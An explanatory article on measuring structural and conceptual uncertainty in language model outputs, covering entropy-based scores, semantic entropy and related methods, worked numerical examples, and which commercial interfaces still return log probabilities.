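# Uncertainty measures over language model outputs and what they say about task success

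## What are structural and conceptual uncertainty, and what are they for?

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, by generating text one small unit at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every unit that could come next. Nearly all of the probability may be on one unit, or it may be spread over many. Structural uncertainty is the spread over possible next units, and so over ways of wording a response. Conceptual uncertainty is how widely the model's possible responses to one prompt differ in meaning. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low.

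Developers measure these spreads because they rarely know in advance whether a response will be good. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, gives four examples of what a system could do with a reliable score: decline to answer, revise an answer that the supplied documents may not support, ask the user to clarify a vague request, or recheck a doubtful chain of reasoning. Each use assumes that the spread of a model's probabilities is related to the quality of its work. Both the existence and the strength of that relationship have to be tested empirically.

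### How a model produces a response

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook, uses the example prompt "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. In the example, "the" follows "all" with probability 0.77, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

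Multiplying hundreds of these probabilities gives an extremely small number, so software usually adds their logarithms, called log probabilities, instead. The token "all" has a log probability of −0.82, and "that" has one of −2.53. The closer the value is to zero, the more likely the token. Some interfaces return log probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each position, and measures of structural uncertainty are calculated from them.

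Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same model and prompt produce the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8% of the time. A sample is one complete response generated this way, and two samples for the same prompt can differ starting with the first word.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every raw score by the temperature before applying the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers that of "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and sampling is nearly greedy, while at 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25. By convention, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Any measure that compares repeated samples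 therefore depends on the temperature, and someone who tested two prompts at different temperatures could not tell whether the prompt or the temperature caused a difference in the results.

Some recent commercial models no longer offer these controls. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's model now ignores. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user posted the error that several GPT-5 models return when asked for log probabilities, but still got some from GPT-5.1.

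Token probabilities don't indicate which continuations mean the same thing. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" give the same answer but consist of different tokens. A common way to compare texts by meaning is to use their embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions.

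Cosine distance measures how far two such lists diverge. For embeddings *a* and *b* it is

$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where the top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. With lists of only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are at a distance of 0.2. Lists that point the same way are at a distance of 0, and lists at right angles are at 1.

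### Two prompts that pull wording and meaning apart

Mohanty (2023), in *Decoding LLM uncertainties for better predictability*, introduced both terms and tried them out on seven prompts. When the prompt was "Who was the first president of the USA?", the model's responses all meant the same thing, and the cosine distances between them were very small. But at one position the tokens "of", "." and "," had similar log probabilities, with "from" well behind, and none of these choices would have changed the substance of the answer. Conceptual uncertainty was extremely low and structural uncertainty relatively high. Mohanty interprets this to mean that the model was certain of its message and less certain of the phrasing, where "certain" refers to how the probability is distributed.

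Conceptual uncertainty exceeded structural uncertainty on only one of Mohanty's seven prompts, and that prompt was contrived. It gave the model three unrelated texts (a sentence about elephants dancing in the moonlight, a paragraph on women who have won Nobel Prizes, and a log of network traffic) and told it to pick one at random and return it exactly. Almost all the uncertainty was at the first token, because the texts begin with "Elephants", "The" and "No", so that token determines which text the model then copies. Entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options, fell close to zero after the opening and mostly stayed there. Mohanty notes exceptions in two of the responses and mentions hallucination, meaning text that the model made up. Structural uncertainty was lower partly because its score averages over every token in a response, so one evenly split token among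 dozens of near-certain ones hardly changes it.

Token probabilities alone don't distinguish the two cases at the moment of choice, since "of" is close in probability to a full stop and "Elephants" is close to "The". Only the text that follows shows that the first choice affects punctuation and the other affects the entire subject. Mohanty set out to build a single score from entropy, but added a second score after finding high entropy where the competing tokens were so similar that the choice made practically no difference.

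The other five prompts gave less tidy results. Mohanty expected "What is the meaning of life?" to produce very high conceptual uncertainty because it has many defensible answers, but it produced very little. The responses were nearly identical in substance and varied only in phrasing, and his best guess was that the model had been tuned to answer such questions in a particular way. Responses to "Write three sentences" also agreed on topics more than such an open prompt would suggest, and adding "about dogs" lowered both scores. When asked to explain quantum physics as a caveman with a limited vocabulary, the model gave responses that agreed in content but varied widely in wording. When the prompt asked for ten random numbers between 0 and 10, entropy jumped at each number, as it should, but the model never repeated a number, although the prompt didn't forbid it. Conceptual uncertainty therefore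 describes how one model responds to a prompt and is a poor guide to how many good answers the prompt allows.

### Origin and aims

The post appeared on October 16, 2023, when Shayan Mohanty was chief executive of Watchful, a San Francisco startup he had co-founded. The post was the second in a series on measuring what prompts do. The first, Thoughtworks' *A surprisingly effective way to estimate token importance in LLM prompts*, estimated how much each token in a prompt mattered by deleting tokens one at a time and measuring the shift in the embedding.

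Watchful developed its uncertainty scores because users had little access to the inside of commercial models. Mohanty told the trade news site BigDATAwire in November 2023 that a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic could get a response to a prompt or an embedding of a text, but could see nothing of the model's workings. Watchful released the scores that month as free, open-source software. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, later hired seven of Watchful's staff, including Mohanty, and acquired its intellectual property but not its business operations. The post is now on Thoughtworks' research site.

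These terms are not standard. Liang and colleagues use "structural" for the internal updates that a network's components make as it computes, and *Structural Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning* uses it for instability in how a model ranks its own lines of reasoning. Mohanty measures structural uncertainty with the SU score, which averages entropy over tokens, and conceptual uncertainty with the CU score, which combines cosine distances. Other researchers measure the same spreads quite differently.

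Mohanty hoped developers could use the scores in three ways. First, they could judge how predictable a prompt is, which matters when an application inserts changing data into a fixed template and developers need to know which inputs will produce odd responses. Second, they could decide when to stop rewriting a prompt and instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. The post sets no threshold for switching. Third, they could compare models on a common scale and choose the one best suited to a task.

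All three hopes depend on the scores tracking results, and the post provides no evidence that they do. It describes scores for its seven prompts but reports no success rates. Mohanty checked whether the scores "aligned with our intuition", which is a reasonable first check on a new measure but a weak basis for choosing a model. He called the work a jumping-off point and left the prediction of failures for later.

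### Task success, uncertainty and confidence

Task success means that a response meets a stated criterion, which may be agreement with a reference answer for a factual question or passing a set of tests for a programming task. The choice of criterion affects which responses count as successes. If the reference answer is "George Washington", the response "It was Washington" fails if the wording must match exactly but passes if only the meaning must match. Liang and colleagues complain that papers on uncertainty often leave the criterion implicit and then compare results that rest on different criteria.

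No such answer key gives the correct amount of uncertainty for a prompt, so researchers can only test whether uncertainty correlates with something they can check, usually success. The random-pick prompt shows why uncertainty and success need separate definitions. A response to that prompt succeeds if it exactly reproduces one of the three texts, so a model that always did this and chose evenly among the texts would have high conceptual uncertainty and a perfect success rate.

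Confidence differs from uncertainty, although many papers treat the two as opposites. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes them for language models. Uncertainty, *U*(*x*), depends only on the prompt *x* and describes the range of possible responses. Confidence, *C*(*x*, *s*), also depends on a particular response *s*, and a useful confidence score is higher when that response is more likely to be correct. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.7, Lyon 0.2 and Toulouse 0.1. Uncertainty describes the spread over all three cities, so it is the same whichever one the model names. Confidence, measured by probability, is 0.7 if the model answers Paris and 0.1 if it answers Toulouse.

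The SU and CU scores both average over several responses to a prompt, so they measure prompt-level uncertainty. They can flag a question on which the model's responses vary widely, but they cannot identify which response is good. Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work for using prompt-level uncertainty to predict whether a particular response is correct, and in their experiments confidence was the more reliable indicator.

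A response's probability is the simplest confidence score, but it is easy to overinterpret. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the probability of generating an answer is not the same as the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model is trained to give its best guess, and the evidence makes Paris 60% likely to be right and every other city less likely. The best policy is to answer "Paris" every time, so training pushes the probability of generating "Paris" towards 1, while the chance that it is right stays at 60%.

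## How is uncertainty about wording measured?

All measures of structural uncertainty start from token probabilities, but they differ in which probabilities they use and how they combine them. Mohanty chose entropy over perplexity, a common measure described below, because dividing entropy by its maximum gives a value between 0 and 1, while perplexity has no upper limit.

### The SU score

At each position in a response, the interface returns log probabilities *l*₁ to *l*ₘ for the *m* likeliest tokens. Raising *e* to the power of each one recovers the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ. The normalised entropy of the position is

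$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, l_i}{\log m}$$

The numerator is the entropy, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The denominator is the entropy of *m* equally likely tokens. The SU score is the mean of *H* over the positions in each response, averaged over the responses.

If three tokens at a position have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their log probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, and the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39, or 1.04 nats. Dividing by the maximum for three tokens, log 3 or 1.10, gives a normalised entropy of 0.95. If the response's nine other positions each have a normalised entropy of 0.05, the response's mean is 0.14. If a second response has a mean of 0.20, the SU score for the prompt is 0.17. Every response has equal weight in the final average, so a token in a ten-token response counts ten times as much as one in a hundred-token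 response.

### What a short list of tokens leaves out

A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, but commercial interfaces return probabilities for at most 20 of them. Mohanty writes that the normalised value lies between 0 and 1. That is always true if the returned probabilities add up to 1, but those on a short list often add up to less.

Suppose an interface returns only the five most likely tokens, each with a probability of 0.04. The formula gives an entropy of 0.64 nats and a normalised value of 0.40. But the other 80% of the probability is spread over at least 20 unlisted tokens, because none of them can have a probability above 0.04. The true entropy is therefore at least 3.22 nats. The formula gives this choice among 25 or more tokens less than half the score of the three-way choice above.

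One possible fix is to rescale the five probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each becomes 0.20 and the normalised value becomes 1.0, which is suitably high. But five tokens that share all the probability equally also score 1.0, so the score can no longer be used to distinguish a five-way choice from a much wider one. A developer can tell the two apart by also recording the unlisted probability.

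Very short lists also cause problems. Two returned tokens at 0.37 each have an entropy of 0.74 nats, and dividing by log 2 gives 1.06, which is above the supposed maximum of 1. The result can exceed 1 only when *m* is 2. When *m* is 1, the formula divides by zero.

The score also depends on *m*, even when the list misses almost no probability. If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and all other tokens have practically none, the normalised entropy is 0.95 with three returned tokens, 0.65 with five and 0.35 with twenty. Mohanty hoped to compare models on a common scale, which requires at least the same *m* for every model.

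### Other measures built on token probabilities

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 uncertainty measures, including several older and simpler ones. The simplest is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of this product, so it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the exact words it produced. The response "all the", which had a probability of 0.34 in the earlier toy example, scores 1.08.

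Perplexity starts from the same number but divides it by the number of tokens, which gives 0.54 for "all the". The usual definition then raises *e* to that power, giving 1.72, the same perplexity as choosing evenly among 1.72 tokens at each step. *Why Don't You Know?* instead calls the average itself, 0.54 here, perplexity. Both versions rank responses in the same order, but their values are not interchangeable.

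Sequence probability and perplexity use only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the response, while entropy also uses the probabilities of the alternatives. At the first position of the toy example, the negative log probability is 0.82 if the program picks "all" and 2.53 if it picks "that", but the entropy is 1.21 nats in both cases. Mean token entropy averages the entropy over all positions in a response, and it is low when the model had few likely alternatives across those positions. The SU score is a version of mean token entropy that uses only the top *m* tokens, divides by log *m* and averages over several responses.

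Sequence entropy is the spread of probability over whole responses. Nobody can list all of them, since even two options at each of 50 positions make more than a quadrillion responses. Researchers instead draw *M* samples and average their negative log probabilities:

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the *i*th sample. This works because likely responses come up often and contribute small values, while unlikely ones come up rarely and contribute large values. With enough samples, the average approaches the entropy, provided that the log probabilities describe the same temperature that produced the samples. A normalised version divides each sample's log probability by its length before averaging. Both versions are prompt-level measures, like the SU score.

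### Length and the decisive token

Longer responses raise some of these measures and lower others. Suppose a two-token response and a 50-token response each have one position where two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. At every other position, one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, and the program picks the likelier one. For sequence entropy, assume that the same splits occur whichever tokens came before.

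| Measure | 2 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (negative log) | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| Sequence entropy (nats) | 0.75 | 3.44 |
| Perplexity | 1.42 | 1.02 |
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| SU score (*m* = 2) | 0.54 | 0.10 |

The first two measures add up over every token, so they rise as the response gets longer, even when the extra tokens are routine. A model that answers in a full sentence therefore looks less certain than one that gives only a name. The last three measures are averages, or a function of an average in the case of perplexity, so routine tokens dilute the effect of the open choice. The 50-token response has an SU score of 0.10. A response with a normalised entropy of 0.2 at every position would score twice as high, even if the only uncertainty were between commas and full stops.

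Mohanty's random-pick prompt is an extreme case. If the model is equally likely to choose each of the three texts and then copies the chosen one without error, the sequence entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats, however long the texts are. If each text has 100 tokens, the mean token entropy is 0.011 nats.

Whether to divide an uncertainty score by length depends on what the extra tokens are. Each added sentence in a biography is another chance to get a fact wrong, so a higher score for a longer response may be fair. A polite opening adds tokens but hardly any risk of error. *Why Don't You Know?* limited the problem by instructing every model to answer in one short sentence, which would not work for someone who needs a report or a program.

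### Weighting and merging tokens

Some researchers try to give the decisive tokens more weight. TokenSAR, a 2024 method, multiplies each token's negative log probability by a weight. A separate model sets the weight by comparing the meaning of the response with and without that token. The more the meaning changes, the larger the weight. In the 50-token example, the average negative log probability is 0.02. If the open choice had half the total weight, the weighted average would be 0.35, the same as for the two-token response. The result depends on how well the separate model identifies the important words.

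Weighting doesn't help when the probability at the important position is split between synonyms. If a model gives "TV" a probability of 0.5 and "television" 0.4, the chosen token looks uncertain, although the model has put 90% of its probability on one meaning. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping similar tokens in the model's vocabulary into clusters, using the model's own token embeddings. The clustering is done once, before any questions arrive. As the model responds, the program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in the chosen token's cluster.

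The program also counts any token that matches the beginning of the text that follows. If the response continues with "television", then "tele" and "televis" count too, because they could have led to the same word. With *T*ᵢ as the set of tokens that qualify at position *i*, the uncertainty of the response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t \in T_i} p(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before position *i*. For "TV" and "television", merging lowers the uncertainty at that position from 0.5 to 0.1. The formula multiplies across positions, so longer responses still tend to score higher.

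Cao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of factual questions, using six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Merging beat plain sequence probability in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by 0.011 to 0.057. The largest gain was on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B, where AUROC rose from 0.770 to 0.827. Nearly all of this gain came from the clusters, since AUROC was 0.777 without them and 0.826 without the matching of word beginnings.

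The method also adds little computing time, since it needs only one response and no second model. Claim Conditioned Probability, an earlier method, also works from one response but uses a separate model to judge whether one text implies another. Cao and colleagues report that their method adds 98% less computing time on average and that its accuracy is competitive.

Its main weakness is that the clusters ignore context, so a word with several meanings can end up in a cluster where it doesn't belong. Cao and colleagues expect models to give such unsuitable tokens very low probabilities in practice. The method also merges only single tokens, so it can miss sentences that mean the same thing but continue with different words. In Mohanty's example about the first president, "of" and a full stop are not synonyms, but the completed sentences have the same meaning. Liang and colleagues describe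 a small model whose probability was spread over many phrasings when it answered an opinion question, although the sampled answers all took the same position. Detecting this agreement requires grouping whole responses by meaning.

### Which interfaces return log probabilities?

The measures differ in how much data they need. Sequence probability and perplexity require only the log probability of the generated token at each position. The SU score requires at least two log probabilities per position, and exact mean token entropy requires them for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, has access to all of these values. OpenAI and Google return much less, and both have withdrawn log probabilities from some of their newer models.

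At OpenAI, access to log probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can be set to "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, doesn't support log probabilities. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, doesn't mention them. A developer who turns reasoning off to get log probabilities measures the model in a different mode from the one OpenAI recommends for hard problems.

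Models may still return too few log probabilities for an SU score. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models from the GPT-5 series, and all four returned the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five candidates per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error whenever asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted to use log probabilities to measure confidence in classification labels received an empty list after requiring the output to follow a fixed data format.

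Older models that answer without a reasoning stage are easier to measure. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o without a shutdown date, though some of their variants have one. *Why Don't You Know?* applied measures based on token probabilities to GPT-4.1.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, and suggested using them for classification and for checking answers based on retrieved documents. An older copy of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives a range of 1 to 20 candidate tokens per position. It notes that the chosen token may not be the top candidate, so anyone calculating a sequence's probability has to look up the chosen token's log probability. A newer Japanese copy of the same page, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, no longer has the section with these details.

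In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities. The reply was that 3.x models no longer return them and that this was intended. It is less clear whether Gemini 2.5 models still do. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

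Developers can't calculate any of the measures described here for models that return no log probabilities. They can still send the same prompt several times and compare the outputs.

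## How is uncertainty about meaning measured?

Measures of conceptual uncertainty compare several responses to the same prompt, and most need only the text of those responses. They differ in how they determine whether two responses mean the same thing and how they combine the results into one number.

### The CU score

Mohanty's CU score is the average of two mean cosine distances. The first is the distance between whole responses, averaged over all pairs. The second compares unfinished text with the finished response. At each position, the program takes the text so far, adds each candidate token in turn, and computes an embedding of the result. It then measures how far each of these partial responses is from the complete one. The formula is

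$$CU = \frac{1}{2}\,MCD + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} D_j$$

where *MCD* is the mean distance between whole responses, *C* is the number of responses and *D*ⱼ is the mean distance between response *j* and its partial versions. If the two means are 0.2 and 0.4, the CU score is 0.3.

Suppose the model gives the same response every time. The first mean falls to 0, but the second can stay at 0.4, because "George" doesn't mean the same as "George Washington was the first president of the USA". The CU score is 0.2, although the responses didn't vary. A prompt with means of 0.1 and 0.2 would score only 0.15, so it would look more certain than the prompt that always gets the same response.

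Mohanty added the second half to capture how far responses could have spread if the model had picked other tokens. But each partial response stops at the alternative token, so the formula doesn't account for what would have followed. For example, one partial response to the random-pick prompt is just "The", which contains nothing about Nobel Prizes. The formula also gives every candidate token equal weight, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.0001, and it requires candidate tokens that many newer models don't return. Developers can avoid all these problems by using only the first half.

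### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a measure that groups responses by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed the measure further.

The program usually draws ten samples, then tests pairs of them for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so two texts with the same meaning entail each other. A classifier labels each direction as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its input includes the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for this task. When they checked it against 300 hand-labelled responses, it was right 92.7% of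 the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

The program goes through the samples one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the sample joins that group. A sample that matches no group starts a new one. The semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

where *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i*. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats with or without grouping. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

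When token probabilities are unavailable, the program estimates each group's probability as its share of the samples. The resulting measure is called discrete semantic entropy. If ten samples split into groups of seven, two and one, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.36 × 0.7 + 1.61 × 0.2 + 2.30 × 0.1, or 0.80 nats. The largest share, 0.7, can also serve as a confidence score for the most common answer.

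Token probabilities can be used to give likelier responses more weight. Farquhar and colleagues average the log probabilities of the tokens in each response, so that long responses aren't penalised, and convert the average back to a probability. Suppose this gives 0.6 for each of the seven responses in the largest group, 0.3 for each of the two in the next group and 0.2 for the remaining response. The group totals are 4.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum, 5, gives 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04. The semantic entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.53 nats because the minority answers had low probabilities. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, the versions with and without token probabilities performed about equally well, so a developer loses little by using only the text of the responses.

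### Where grouping goes wrong

Answers can agree without being equivalent. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some responses gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups, which made the semantic entropy misleadingly high.

For short answers about people's lives, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This fixes the BSkyB case but can make the result depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" contradicts it and starts a second group, and the entropy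 is 0.64 nats.

Longer texts cause a different problem, because two biographies of the same person can both be accurate yet cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. The program calculated the semantic entropy of each question's answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. If GPT-4 refused every time, its answers would form one group and look perfectly certain, so the program set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

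### Graded similarity

Semantic entropy treats any two meanings as either identical or entirely different. Lin and colleagues give the example of the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", where "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither. Their alternative treats the responses as points in a network and links each pair with a weight equal to their similarity, such as the entailment probability averaged over both directions. If *W* is the matrix of weights and *D* is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph Laplacian and the uncertainty score are

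$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_{k} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of *L*, which reflect how the network divides into clusters. If all similarities are 0 or 1 and the groups are clear-cut, *U* is simply the number of groups. Otherwise it acts as a continuous count of meanings. For two responses with similarity *a*, it works out as 2/(1 + *a*), so a similarity of 0.5 gives 1.33 meanings.

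Kernel language entropy (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calculates entropy from a matrix of similarities between responses. It scales the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, which makes its eigenvalues add up to 1 too. The eigenvalues then replace probabilities in the entropy formula. For two responses with a similarity of 0.5, the scaled matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56 nats. Semantic entropy would be 0 if the two responses were in the same group and 0.69 if they weren't.

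Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. If responses have a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the split of seven, two and one produces eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the result is again 0.80 nats. The two measures differ when responses are related but not equivalent. Their measure gives a lower score to a model that names ten closely related things than to one that names ten unrelated things, while semantic entropy gives both the same score. On the two largest models that Nikitin and colleagues tested, their preferred version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in nine of ten combinations of model and question set.

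Embedding dispersion, an even simpler measure, averages the cosine distances between responses, as the first half of the CU score does. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe entailment and embedding similarity as the two main ways to compare sampled responses. The choice between them is independent of the formula applied afterward. For example, *CSS* (2024) calculates Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue sum from embeddings instead of entailment scores.

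The table compares three of the measures on ten responses. Responses in the same group are assumed to be identical in meaning, with a cosine distance of 0, and those in different groups are assumed to be unrelated, with a distance of 0.5.

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Eigenvalue sum | Embedding dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.28 |
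| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 3 | 0.37 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.50 |

The eigenvalue sum is the same whether ten responses split 9 to 1 or 5 to 5 between two meanings. Semantic entropy is higher for a 7, 2, 1 split than for a 5, 5 split, but embedding dispersion is lower. The measures can therefore rank prompts differently even when there is no disagreement about which responses match in meaning.

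Graded similarity can also miss an important difference between answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The answers differ by one letter, so their embeddings are probably close together and their dispersion is probably low. A good entailment classifier would put them in separate groups.

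Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that all these measures are forms of clustering. To check how often the measures agree in practice, they compared the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy to the 10% with the highest eigenvalue sum, using one model and one question set. Questions on both lists made up 13.4% of those on at least one. If each list had 100 questions, about 24 would be on both, compared with 10 expected by chance.

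### Settings that change the score

Temperature can have a large effect on semantic entropy. If three one-word answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The semantic entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats, although the model and prompt are the same. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on a set of trivia questions at 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to reveal alternatives but still fairly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. They also generated a separate response at 0.1 and used it to judge the model's accuracy.

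Short answers often come out identical even at a temperature of 1. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that take images as well as text. Ten responses to a multiple-choice question fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. With so few groups, many questions get a semantic entropy of exactly zero, so the score can't be used to rank them.

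Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of samples were duplicates when answers were two to four tokens long. They propose replacing random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most likely partial responses at each step and ends with a set of distinct ones, and then weighting each response by its probability. For measures that compare an answer with its alternatives, beam search performed well with three to five responses, while random sampling improved more slowly and was still behind at 15. The method requires token probabilities. Without them, duplicates are useful because the number of repeats is the only evidence of how likely an answer is.

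The matching rule also affects which responses are grouped together. Suppose the classifier gives a pair of responses a probability of 0.3 for entailment, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues would keep the pair separate, because they group two responses only if the classifier labels both directions as entailment. Lin and colleagues would group the pair, because their version of the method requires only that entailment be more likely than contradiction in both directions.

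Embedding measures don't need a matching rule, but they depend on the embedding model, which Mohanty's formula doesn't specify. Two embedding models can give different distances for the same pair of sentences, so CU scores from different models aren't comparable.

### Why a few samples give too low an entropy

Ten samples can contain at most ten meanings, so discrete semantic entropy estimated from them can't exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats. If a model's answers were spread evenly over 50 meanings, the true entropy would be 3.91 nats. The estimate can also be too low on average when there are only two meanings. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33 nats, but there is a 35% chance that all ten samples have the first meaning, which makes the estimate 0. Some sets of ten samples give an estimate that is too high, but the average estimate is 0.27 nats.

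In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed that discrete semantic entropy is too low and corrected it by estimating how many meanings the model could produce. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) start from the missing mass, the total probability of the meanings that haven't appeared in the samples. A classic estimate is the share of samples whose meaning appeared only once. For the split of seven, two and one, that is 0.1. But if all ten samples differ in meaning, the estimate is 1, which leaves no probability for the meanings that did appear, and the standard correction based on it fails.

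SENECA looks for a value of the missing mass that is consistent with itself. The program guesses a value *m*, shrinks the observed shares to make room for it and divides *m* among the unseen meanings. It then works out how much probability a new set of samples would be expected to miss. The right *m* is the one for which this equals *m*:

$$m = (1-m)\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(1-(1-m)p_i\bigr)^n + m\left(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\right)^n$$

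Here *p*ᵢ is the observed share of group *i*, *n* is the number of samples and *ν* is the number of unseen meanings, which comes from a separate estimate. With *q*ᵢ = (1 − *m*)*p*ᵢ as the reduced shares, the corrected entropy is

$$-\sum_i \frac{q_i \log q_i}{1-(1-q_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability *q*ᵢ appears at least once in *n* samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight, to make up for similarly rare meanings that didn't appear.

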